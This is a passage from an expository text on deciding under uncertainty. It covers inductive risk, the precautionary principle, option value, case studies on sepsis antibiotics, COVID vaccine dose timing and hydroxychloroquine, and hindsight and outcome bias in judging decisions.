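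Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that a scientist deciding whether to accept a hypothesis must weigh the harm of being wrong as well as the evidence. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

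Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. The argument from inductive risk concerns what scientists should accept on other people's behalf, so it doesn't rely on the disputed view that the stakes affect what someone knows.

Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet might reasonably require 95% before inoculating pet monkeys, and a physician 99.99% before inoculating children. The scientist can't work out from the hypothesis that the batch is safe how bad a mistake would be, since it leaves open what people will use the vaccine for. Accepting the hypothesis would mislead the physician, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for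 everyone who needs less. If she reports the 99% instead, both can make the right choice.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, so she has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble science as we know it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability.

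Jeffrey's answer seems right about the doctor, who can have a credence of 0.4 without being convinced that 0.4 is the correct figure. But a scientist who publishes a figure has to decide when it is good enough to publish, and that depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. She argues that scientists take risks on other people's behalf long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study's count of liver tumours in the females. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification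 system that was supposed to make the job clearer, but they still disagreed about some slides and decided those by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may leave the public with too little protection, while one who calls them all malignant may cause needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologist would normally make either bias less important, because it would affect every group of rats alike. That couldn't fully work here, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

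Choosing a statistical standard raises the same problem. A stricter standard for calling a difference significant produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only a better study can reduce both, and Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats. Each dose group in the Dow study had 50 females, so if the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, that group would most likely contain no extra case, and someone would still have to decide whether to treat the dose as safe.

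Scientists can leave some of these judgments to regulators. The seven pathologists could have published their votes on each slide, so that regulators could decide how to count the borderline cases. But an official can't review every decision in a two-year experiment, so the scientists have to make many of them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, takes a similar middle position, agreeing with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defending his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

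When scientists can report a probability, Jeffrey's advice also keeps people from allowing for the same danger twice. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a patient is infected, but reports 0.3 to be on the safe side. The doctor's threshold for giving the drug is 0.25, which already reflects that missing an infection is worse than treating a healthy patient. Because 0.3 is above the threshold, she will give the drug and score 90, although withholding it would have had an expected score of 92.

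### The precautionary principle

Governments have to make similar decisions about chemicals and technologies that might be dangerous. The precautionary principle is a family of rules about what to do before the evidence is in.

Weak versions of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that countries facing serious or irreversible environmental damage should not put off cost-effective measures merely because they lack full scientific certainty. The Wingspread Declaration, a stronger version issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Some strong versions require the activity to stop until scientists show that it will do no damage.

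The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he gives the example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which is worth spending a lot of money to remove even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen.

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who insists on years of testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. An expensive limit on arsenic in tap water may drive people to dig private wells that contain even more. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They notice what they might lose by a change more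 than what they might gain, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs denies that the principle ignores trade-offs or requires the removal of all risk. He says its purpose is to make firms investigate their products before anyone is harmed. That is a good reason to make firms produce the evidence, but it doesn't settle how much they should have to produce. A regulator who asks for too much still keeps good drugs off the market.

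In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle itself. He describes the problem as a dilemma in which critics call weak versions of the principle trivial and strong ones incoherent. A common reply is to apply the principle only when there is some minimum of evidence for a danger. Steel rejects this reply because the precaution may have dangers that also meet the minimum, and then the principle still counts both for and against taking the precaution.

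Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how serious the harm is, how good the evidence for it is, and what precaution to take. People can fill in the blanks differently for different problems, but the version they use to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution ("consistency"). Among the precautions that pass this test, they should prefer the cheaper ones ("efficiency"). They must also avoid any rule that would let scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely.

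In the doctor's case, giving the drug to a healthy patient leaves him 10 points worse off than he could have been, and withholding it from an infected patient leaves him 30 points worse off. If she must avoid any act that might leave the patient at least 10 points worse off, she can neither give the drug nor withhold it, which illustrates Sunstein's objection. If the threshold is 20 points, she can't withhold the drug but may give it, so this version is consistent.

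But under the 20-point version, she would also have to give the drug if the probability of infection were only 0.01, even though withholding it would then have an expected score of 99.6. To avoid this, she has to set a minimum probability of infection for the rule to apply, and the right minimum is 0.25, the action threshold. Steel's template therefore adds little when someone can estimate the probabilities and the harms. It is more useful when nobody can, as with many new technologies, but then people have little information for filling in its blanks.

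Steel's treatment of climate change has the same strength and weakness. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls the possible effects of warming catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. He does not consider the estimated cost of an effective carbon tax, 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, a catastrophe. A rule that requires precautions against catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also counting against it. The reviewer objects that Steel never defines "catastrophic", so it is unclear how to compare a health disaster with an economic one. Steel also wants scientists, regulators and the governments that direct them all to be precautionary, and the reviewer worries that this could count the same harm two or three times, which is the mistake made by the laboratory that reports 0.3 instead of 0.2.

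### Keeping options open

Economists have found a more precise reason for caution when one option is irreversible and you expect to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed the choice of whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose future value is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analyzed a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers showed that planners who replace the uncertain future benefits with their average will choose the irreversible option too often.

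An example with invented numbers shows why. Clearing a forest for farming is worth 50 now and another 50 later. Leaving it standing is worth 20 now, and later it will turn out to be worth either 120, perhaps because it contains a valuable plant, or nothing, with equal probability.

| | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Commit to keeping it forever | 20 | ½ × 120 + ½ × 0 = 60 | 80 |
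| Keep it for now, then decide | 20 | ½ × 120 + ½ × 50 = 85 | 105 |

The planners should clear the forest if they have to make a final decision now, but if they can wait to find out what it is worth, they should leave it standing, because they can still clear it later if it turns out to be worthless. Being able to decide later adds 25 points to the value of keeping the forest. Economists call this added value "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea about people's dislike of risk.

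Option value is a kind of value of information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that it is never negative, using the same inequality that shows why free information can't lower expected utility. The proof assumes that waiting brings knowledge, but not that anyone dislikes risk. If the planners were going to learn nothing, keeping the forest would be worth only 80 and they should clear it today. The gain from waiting must also exceed what the planners give up now. Here they give up 30 points of farming for an average gain of 35 later, so if farming were worth 60 now instead of 50, they should clear the forest at once.

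The original argument also assumes what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If the planners could find out what the soil can grow only by farming part of the forest, the wish to learn would be a reason to begin on a small scale.

There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. The study found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but that this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

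Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter gives global warming as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if the danger turns out to be small, but the warming that happens during a delay may also be impossible to undo. The doctor can't undo the two hours her patient spends without treatment. Anyone who wants to keep options open has to consider which options each choice, including waiting, would close, and how much losing them would matter. This favours waiting in the forest, but it may favour starting the drug in the doctor's case, if she can stop it later.

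### Starting before the result arrives

So far the doctor has had to choose between giving the full course of the drug now and waiting two hours for the test with no treatment. Each has an expected score of 90. Suppose she can also start the drug now and stop it if the test comes back negative. A healthy patient who stops after two hours has only mild side effects and loses 2 points instead of 10. An infected patient who stops scores 60, the same as if he had never had the drug.

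| Out of 100 patients | Number | Score each |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive test, continues the drug | 36 | 90 |
| Infected, negative test, stops the drug | 4 | 60 |
| Healthy, positive test, continues the drug | 12 | 90 |
| Healthy, negative test, stops the drug | 48 | 98 |

The average is (36 × 90 + 4 × 60 + 12 × 90 + 48 × 98) / 100 = 92.64, which is 2.64 points better than either of the other plans. Infected patients who test positive get the drug without delay, and most healthy patients avoid most of the side effects.

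The new plan also lowers the probability of infection, p, at which she should start the drug. Starting it while the test is running saves 10 points for each infected patient who will test positive (90% of them) and loses 2 points for each healthy patient who will test negative (80% of them). The expected gain and loss are equal when 9p = 1.6(1 − p), so she should start the drug once p is above about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for committing to the whole course. By the same method, the two-hour test is worth running up to a probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.40 when she had to withhold the drug until the result came back.

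| Probability of infection | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Withhold the drug and don't test |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Test, and withhold the drug until the result arrives |
| 0.15 to 0.68 | Start the drug, test, and stop if the result is negative |
| Above 0.68 | Give the full course without testing |

Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave every number in the left-hand column unchanged.

The advantage of starting early depends on how much harm the drug does before she can stop it. If two hours of the drug lowered a healthy patient's score by 7.5 points instead of 2, the plan would score 90, the same as the other two. A surgeon can't undo an operation when a test comes back negative, so may have to choose between the two original plans. The calculation also assumes that the drug doesn't affect the test. If a first dose could hide the infection, the doctor should take the blood sample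 before giving it.

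## What happened when people acted on incomplete medical evidence?

The doctor with the possibly infected patient knows how accurate her test is and how much harm each hour of waiting does. Real doctors and health officials have to estimate both, often from poor data, as they did when treating suspected sepsis, scheduling second doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and giving COVID-19 patients the drug hydroxychloroquine. Later studies show, with varying certainty, how those choices turned out.

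### Antibiotics for suspected sepsis

In sepsis, a severe infection makes organs fail. Antibiotics can treat the infection, but at first doctors often can't tell whether a very ill patient has one. No single test can confirm sepsis or rule it out, according to the latest international guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott et al., 2026). Laboratories grow bacteria from the blood of only 10% to 20% of patients with sepsis.

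The evidence for giving antibiotics quickly in sepsis comes largely from hospital records. In *Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy*, Kumar, Roberts and colleagues (2006) studied 2,731 adults in Canada and the United States with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure falls very low. Of those who received an effective antibiotic within an hour of the drop in blood pressure, 79.9% survived. Over the next six hours, survival fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points for each hour of delay. Half of the patients waited six hours or more.

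Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017), in *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, had far more data, because New York had begun requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report their cases. They analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and how sick each patient was, they found that the odds of dying were 4% higher for each additional hour before antibiotics. About 23% of the patients died, so one more hour would mean roughly 7 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 76 per 1,000 in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

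Part of the gap exists because all of the earlier patients were in shock, while fewer than half of the New York patients were. But how long a doctor can reasonably investigate depends on how much each hour of delay harms the patient. If the invented doctor's patient lost half a point an hour instead of 5, she could wait 20 hours for her imperfect test instead of 2.

Both studies looked back at what doctors had chosen to do, so neither can show that the delay caused the deaths. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which makes fast treatment look worse than it is. In *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments*, for example, a study of 1,559 Norwegian patients, 13.6% of those who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours.

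Bias can also make prompt antibiotics look more effective than they are, because patients with vague symptoms may wait longer for treatment and be more likely to die for reasons other than the delay. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* tested this with 29,647 patients and found that prompt treatment was still associated with fewer deaths after adjusting for symptoms. That makes this explanation less likely, but researchers can adjust only for what the records contain.

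ClinCalc's *Kumar 2006 Brief Summary* (2013) raises two further doubts about the older study. The study covered 15 years, during which hospital care changed in many ways. Also, 52.2% of the patients who started antibiotics before their blood pressure fell died, about the same share as among those who started five or six hours after the fall. If speed were all that mattered, the patients treated earliest should have done best, although people who go into shock despite antibiotics may have infections that are unusually hard to treat.

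The evidence for early antibiotics is strongest for patients in shock. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* followed 3,035 patients in Korea. Deaths were about equally common whether or not patients got antibiotics within an hour (25.7% and 24.6%). After adjustment, treatment within an hour was associated with 34% lower odds of death for patients in shock. For the others, the odds were 15% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit*, in the New York data each hour's delay also had no significant effect for patients who did not need drugs to raise their blood pressure.

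Doctors have to weigh this against the harm of treating people who have no infection. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) reviewed 218 emergency patients given powerful antibiotics for suspected sepsis and found that 35.9% had no bacterial infection. These drugs can cause side effects, including a dangerous gut infection called *C. difficile*, and they encourage resistant bacteria, which harm other patients later. The New York study couldn't measure any of these harms because nearly everyone in it had sepsis.

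Strict deadlines can increase that harm. The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support the campaign's 2016 advice to give antibiotics within an hour, partly because an hour may not be enough time to investigate. In England, the health service tied part of hospitals' budgets to treating sepsis within an hour of diagnosis. *Sepsis*, a critique of such mandates, reports that antibiotic use in emergency departments then rose markedly, including drugs that the same scheme was trying to restrict.

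The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), set different limits for different patients.

| Patient | When to give antibiotics |
|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite septic shock | At once, ideally within 1 hour |
| No shock, sepsis probable or definite | At once, ideally within 1 hour |
| No shock, sepsis possible | Investigate quickly, and treat within 3 hours if the concern remains |
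| No shock, infection unlikely | Hold off and keep watching the patient |

This is close to Pauker and Kassirer's two-threshold scheme. When a patient is in shock, waiting is so dangerous that even a possible case calls for immediate treatment. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence behind all four lines as "very low". It still made the first two recommendations strong, which makes sense if wrongly delaying treatment does much more harm than giving an unnecessary dose.

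The guidelines also advise doctors to keep looking for other explanations after starting antibiotics, and to stop the drugs if they find one. The invented doctor also kept looking, since her test was still running when she started the drug. But starting antibiotics first can hide evidence of an infection. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 325 patients in which blood cultures were positive in 31.4% before antibiotics but in only 19.4% about 70 minutes afterwards, so the drugs hid more than a third of the positive results. Doctors should therefore take the blood first, as long as this doesn't delay treatment.

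### Delaying the second vaccine dose

Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine required two doses, given three weeks apart in its trial. By the end of the month a new variant, later called Alpha, was spreading quickly, and vaccine was scarce. On 30 December the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government, recommended giving as many people as possible a first dose. Its *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) allowed the second Pfizer dose to be given up to 12 weeks after the first.

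The committee had very little evidence about a single dose. In the Pfizer trial, 39 vaccinated people and 82 people who had received a placebo fell ill between the first and second doses, a reduction of 52%. But a vaccine takes time to work, and many of the 39 had probably caught the virus before it could protect them. Public Health England's *Report to JCVI on estimated efficacy of a single dose* (2021) counted only days 15 to 21, when 2 vaccinated people and 18 on placebo fell ill, a reduction of 89% with an uncertainty range of 52% to 97%. Two more cases among the vaccinated would have lowered the estimate to 78%.

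Suppose there are two doses for two equally vulnerable people. The full course was 95% effective, so giving both doses to one person removes 95% of that person's risk. Giving one to each removes 89% of each person's risk, nearly twice as much protection in total. Even if one dose were only 52% effective, the bottom of the range, the two reductions would add up to 104% of one person's risk, slightly more than 95%, so the small number of cases was less of a problem than it seems.

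The bigger gap in the evidence was how long protection lasted. Nearly everyone in the Pfizer trial had the second dose at three weeks, so nobody knew how well one dose worked after about a month. If protection fell below half that of two doses for most of the 12 weeks, spreading the doses out would be the worse choice. JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) relied on data from the AstraZeneca vaccine, for which one dose gave 73% protection from day 22 that probably lasted 12 weeks. The committee saw no strong reason to expect the two vaccines to differ much, and noted that a longer gap between doses improves the response to most vaccines.

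In The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (2021), the committee's deputy chair, Anthony Harnden, and two colleagues estimated how many deaths would result from keeping to the original schedule. They expected every 260 to 330 first doses given to people over 80 to prevent one death, so a million extra first doses would prevent 3,000 to 4,000. This leaves out the deaths that the same million doses would have prevented as second doses. If a full course prevented 95% of deaths, those second doses would have prevented about 200 to 1,100, so the net gain would be roughly 1,900 to 3,600 deaths prevented.

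The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the opposite view on 4 January 2021. It called changes to the schedule "premature" and said that people were misreading the figures for one dose, because 98% of participants in the Pfizer trial had received two (FDA, 2021). It also worried that people with one dose would think they were fully protected and take more risks. These were fair criticisms of the evidence, but the statement gave no estimate of how many people would die while others received their second doses on time. Keeping to the tested schedule also had uncertain results, since nobody had tested it as a way of sharing out scarce vaccine during a surge.

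Officials could change course if they learned that protection from one dose was fading. Public Health England monitored the vaccines from the start of the programme and published its first analysis in February 2021, according to *COVID-19* (2021) by its successor, UKHSA. In May 2021 the government cut the interval between doses to eight weeks because one dose seemed to give less protection against the new Delta variant.

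Imai, Rawson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the effect of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England*, used a model of the epidemic to estimate what would have happened with a three-week interval between doses. They estimated 64,800 deaths between December 2020 and September 2021 under the three-week schedule (95% range 60,200 to 68,900) and 54,700 under the longer one (52,800 to 55,600). By these estimates, the delay prevented about 10,100 deaths and 58,000 hospital admissions. The two ranges for deaths are 4,600 apart at their closest.

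Those ranges don't include all the uncertainty in the model. The team assumed that the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates, and that people would have mixed just as much, even with far more patients in hospital. Ministers would probably have kept restrictions longer, so some of the harm of the three-week schedule would have been a longer lockdown instead of deaths. The main analysis also assumed that protection from one dose did not fade before the second. When the team varied its assumptions about the vaccines, the longer interval still gave better results every time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying the impact of delaying the second COVID-19 vaccine dose in England*, the estimated number of admissions prevented ranged from 39,000 to 211,000.

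Using a separate model, Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* that 4,000 to 9,000 deaths were prevented. The two teams' agreement is reassuring, but both assumed that restrictions would have eased on the same dates.

The committee wanted the longer interval to protect the most vulnerable quickly, but Imai and colleagues estimate that it led to more deaths among older people in spring 2021. One likely reason is that supply grew fast. By mid-February the programme had offered a first dose to everyone over 70, so further first doses went to younger people while older people were still waiting for their second. The large gains came instead in the summer, when the Delta variant arrived. By then the delay had left more people with some protection, and fewer whose second dose had begun to wear off.

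### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, and the evidence for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, came from small studies that disagreed. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes a randomized trial of 30 patients. After a week, the virus was gone from 13 of the 15 who took the drug and 14 of the 15 who didn't. Results from an earlier French trial were more hopeful. Both trials measured whether the virus disappeared, which did not always match whether patients got better.

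On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a trial. On 15 June it withdrew the authorization because it concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their risks, including heart problems, outweighed any likely benefit.

Meanwhile, British hospitals had been randomly assigning patients to receive the drug or not in a trial called RECOVERY. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, report that the trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March, nine days after the researchers submitted their plan, and that 132 hospitals had joined by 3 April. By 8 June, it had 175 hospitals and 11,303 patients.

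The trial was fast because it required little work from busy staff. Almost any hospital patient with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 could join unless their medical history made a treatment too risky, and the main question was whether they were alive after 28 days. The trial tested four drugs at once against a shared comparison group that received the usual care, and the researchers could drop a drug as soon as they had an answer and carry on with the rest. Britain's national health service also helped, because it already had research staff in its hospitals.

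Patients could expect to lose little by joining such a trial, since nobody knew whether any of the drugs would help. A doctor who gave hydroxychloroquine outside a trial took the same risk but learned almost nothing, because she couldn't tell how her patient would have done without the drug.

*Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not prove that the drug kills people, but it ruled out any large benefit. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days (59.6% against 62.9%).

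*Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases With Special Attention to SARS-CoV-2* recounts critics' objection that the doses were too high. Patients took 800 mg at the start and again six hours later, then 400 mg every 12 hours. A lower dose might have been safer, but that wouldn't make it effective. *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, a review of large randomized trials, found that most showed no significant benefit. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* tested the drug on high-risk people outside hospital. Seven of the 190 who took it later went into hospital or died, as did 6 of the 194 who didn't. Those who took it recovered about two days sooner, but they knew they were taking it, which may have affected what they reported.

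People also acted too quickly on evidence against the drug. In spring 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that seemed to show it raised the risk of death, and some trials paused. Outside scientists noticed that the study's figures didn't match official statistics, the journal retracted the paper, and the trials resumed.

RECOVERY's best-known success was the cheap steroid dexamethasone, which reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41.4% to 29.1%. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that the result saved more than 200 lives in Britain in its first month. They also think RECOVERY could have been much faster if more patients had joined. Only about 15% of eligible patients did, and as few as 3% at some hospitals. They calculate that if half had joined, the results could have come out on 9 April and saved about 2,900 lives by mid-July. But 9 April is too early, because the trial counted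 deaths within 28 days, and patients who joined at the end of March would not have reached day 28 by then. Even so, a result in early May would have come six weeks sooner than the actual one.

### How the cases compare

| | Antibiotics for sepsis | Later second doses | Hydroxychloroquine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | High in shock, uncertain otherwise | High, and officials estimated it beforehand | Unknown, and zero if the drug doesn't work |
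| What people could undo | Doctors can stop the drug, but not reverse side effects or resistance | Officials could shorten the interval, but not reverse infections caught during it | Doctors could stop the drug, but not reverse its side effects |
| Provision for learning | Tests on each patient, but no random comparison of waiting times | Monitoring from the start | Little under the US authorization, a large randomized trial in Britain |

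Hydroxychloroquine differs most from the other two cases in how much harm waiting would do. About a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 were dying, which made the situation feel desperate. However, the harm from delaying a drug depends on how likely the drug is to work as well as how dangerous the disease is. If an untested drug has a 1 in 4 chance of preventing 4 deaths per 100 patients and otherwise causes 2, giving it to everyone would cause an average of one extra death per 200 patients. But for the vaccine, trials had already shown a large benefit, and the main uncertainty was how long protection from one dose would last.

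All three choices were partly reversible, so acting early kept some options open. But being able to stop is useful only if someone finds out when to stop. Doctors treating sepsis usually learn more about each patient within days. But twenty years after the data that Kumar and colleagues used, they still don't know how much an hour's delay matters for a patient who is not in shock, while RECOVERY produced an answer about hydroxychloroquine in under three months. Randomly assigning patients in shock to wait would be hard to justify, but for possible sepsis without shock, the guidelines already allow up to three hours, so a trial could compare shorter and longer waits within that limit.

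Researchers can also randomize whole hospitals. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial with 60,055 patients in which some wards introduced electronic sepsis alerts and staff training earlier than others. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts. Patients without sepsis benefited too, so faster antibiotics can't be the whole explanation. Still, the trial shows that hospitals can test a quicker response without withholding treatment from anyone they know to be infected.

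Three chosen cases cannot show how often acting early helps. These three are well known partly because researchers later studied them closely, and other cases could have made acting early look better or worse. A fairer sample would include every treatment doctors thought worth trying, whether or not it worked. The four drugs that RECOVERY tested first are a small sample of that kind, and only dexamethasone reduced deaths.

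A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was good. Delaying second doses prevented many deaths largely because of the Delta variant, which nobody on the committee could have foreseen. Imai and colleagues think the longer interval would probably still have helped, but by less, if the Delta wave had come three months later.

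## How should a hurried decision be judged afterwards?

People who review a decision, such as Britain's decision to delay second vaccine doses, usually know how it turned out. Experiments show that this knowledge makes the result seem more predictable than it was, and makes the decision seem better or worse depending on the result.

### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), measured how much more likely a result seems once people believe it happened, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible results. Some read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying that one of the four results had happened, whether or not it really had.

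| Result of the war | Estimate by students told no result | Estimate by students told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all the events, the estimate rose in each of 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of British officers growing cautious only after bad defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. A reviewer who knows the result can therefore easily think that someone missed an obvious clue.

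Some of this could be sensible learning, since a result is evidence about what was likely to happen. So Fischhoff asked some other students to answer as if they didn't know the result, and others to guess how students who didn't know it had answered. Knowing the result still raised estimates by 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 points in the second. The second group's task is close to what a reviewer has to do.

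Later evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a 2021 study in which Chen and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. But when Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025), they found an effect of only 0.12, with no significant difference between people who knew the result and people who didn't. The effect is probably real, but it seems to be much weaker in some settings than in others.

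Even moderate hindsight bias could make a correct decision look wrong. Suppose a doctor gives the drug when the probability of infection is 0.30, and the patient turns out to be healthy. If knowing this makes a reviewer underestimate the probability of infection by 11 percentage points, she will put it at 0.19. That is below the 0.25 threshold for giving the drug, so she will conclude that the doctor should have withheld it.

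### Outcome bias

People also let the result affect their opinion of a decision when they know exactly how likely each result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The odds favour operating, which gives him 13.8 more years on average (92% of 15), compared with 10 years in pain without it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

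Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have counted. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey had 40 people rate choices between gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. His choice of the safe $200 also scored higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3).

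In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version.

| Who decided to operate | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed | Effect size | Effect size in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

Both effect sizes are in standard deviations, but the two studies are hard to compare. The students in 1988 rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. The 2023 study used only one case. It also had no group that read about the decision without its result, so it can't show whether success raises people's opinion or failure lowers it.

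Most people in the 2023 study thought they should take the result into account, rating this above 4 out of 5 on average. Only 44 thought they shouldn't, and even they rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded (1.71, against 0.96 when it failed). So outcome bias may be partly a lapse and partly a considered opinion about how to judge people.

Judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly is reasonable when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew or did. Suppose half of a hospital's surgeons are careful and lose 5% of their patients, while the other half are careless and lose 20%. If all you know is that a patient died, the probability that the surgeon was careless rises from 0.5 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. If you already know the surgeon was careful, the death is no evidence of carelessness. A hospital can therefore reduce outcome bias by letting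 reviewers read the records and rate the decision before they learn the result.

### A sensible method and a bad choice

Even if we ignore how a decision turned out, we still have to settle what to judge. In an example from Thorstad, someone who needs a hotel room for a conference decides to satisfice by taking the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her booking.

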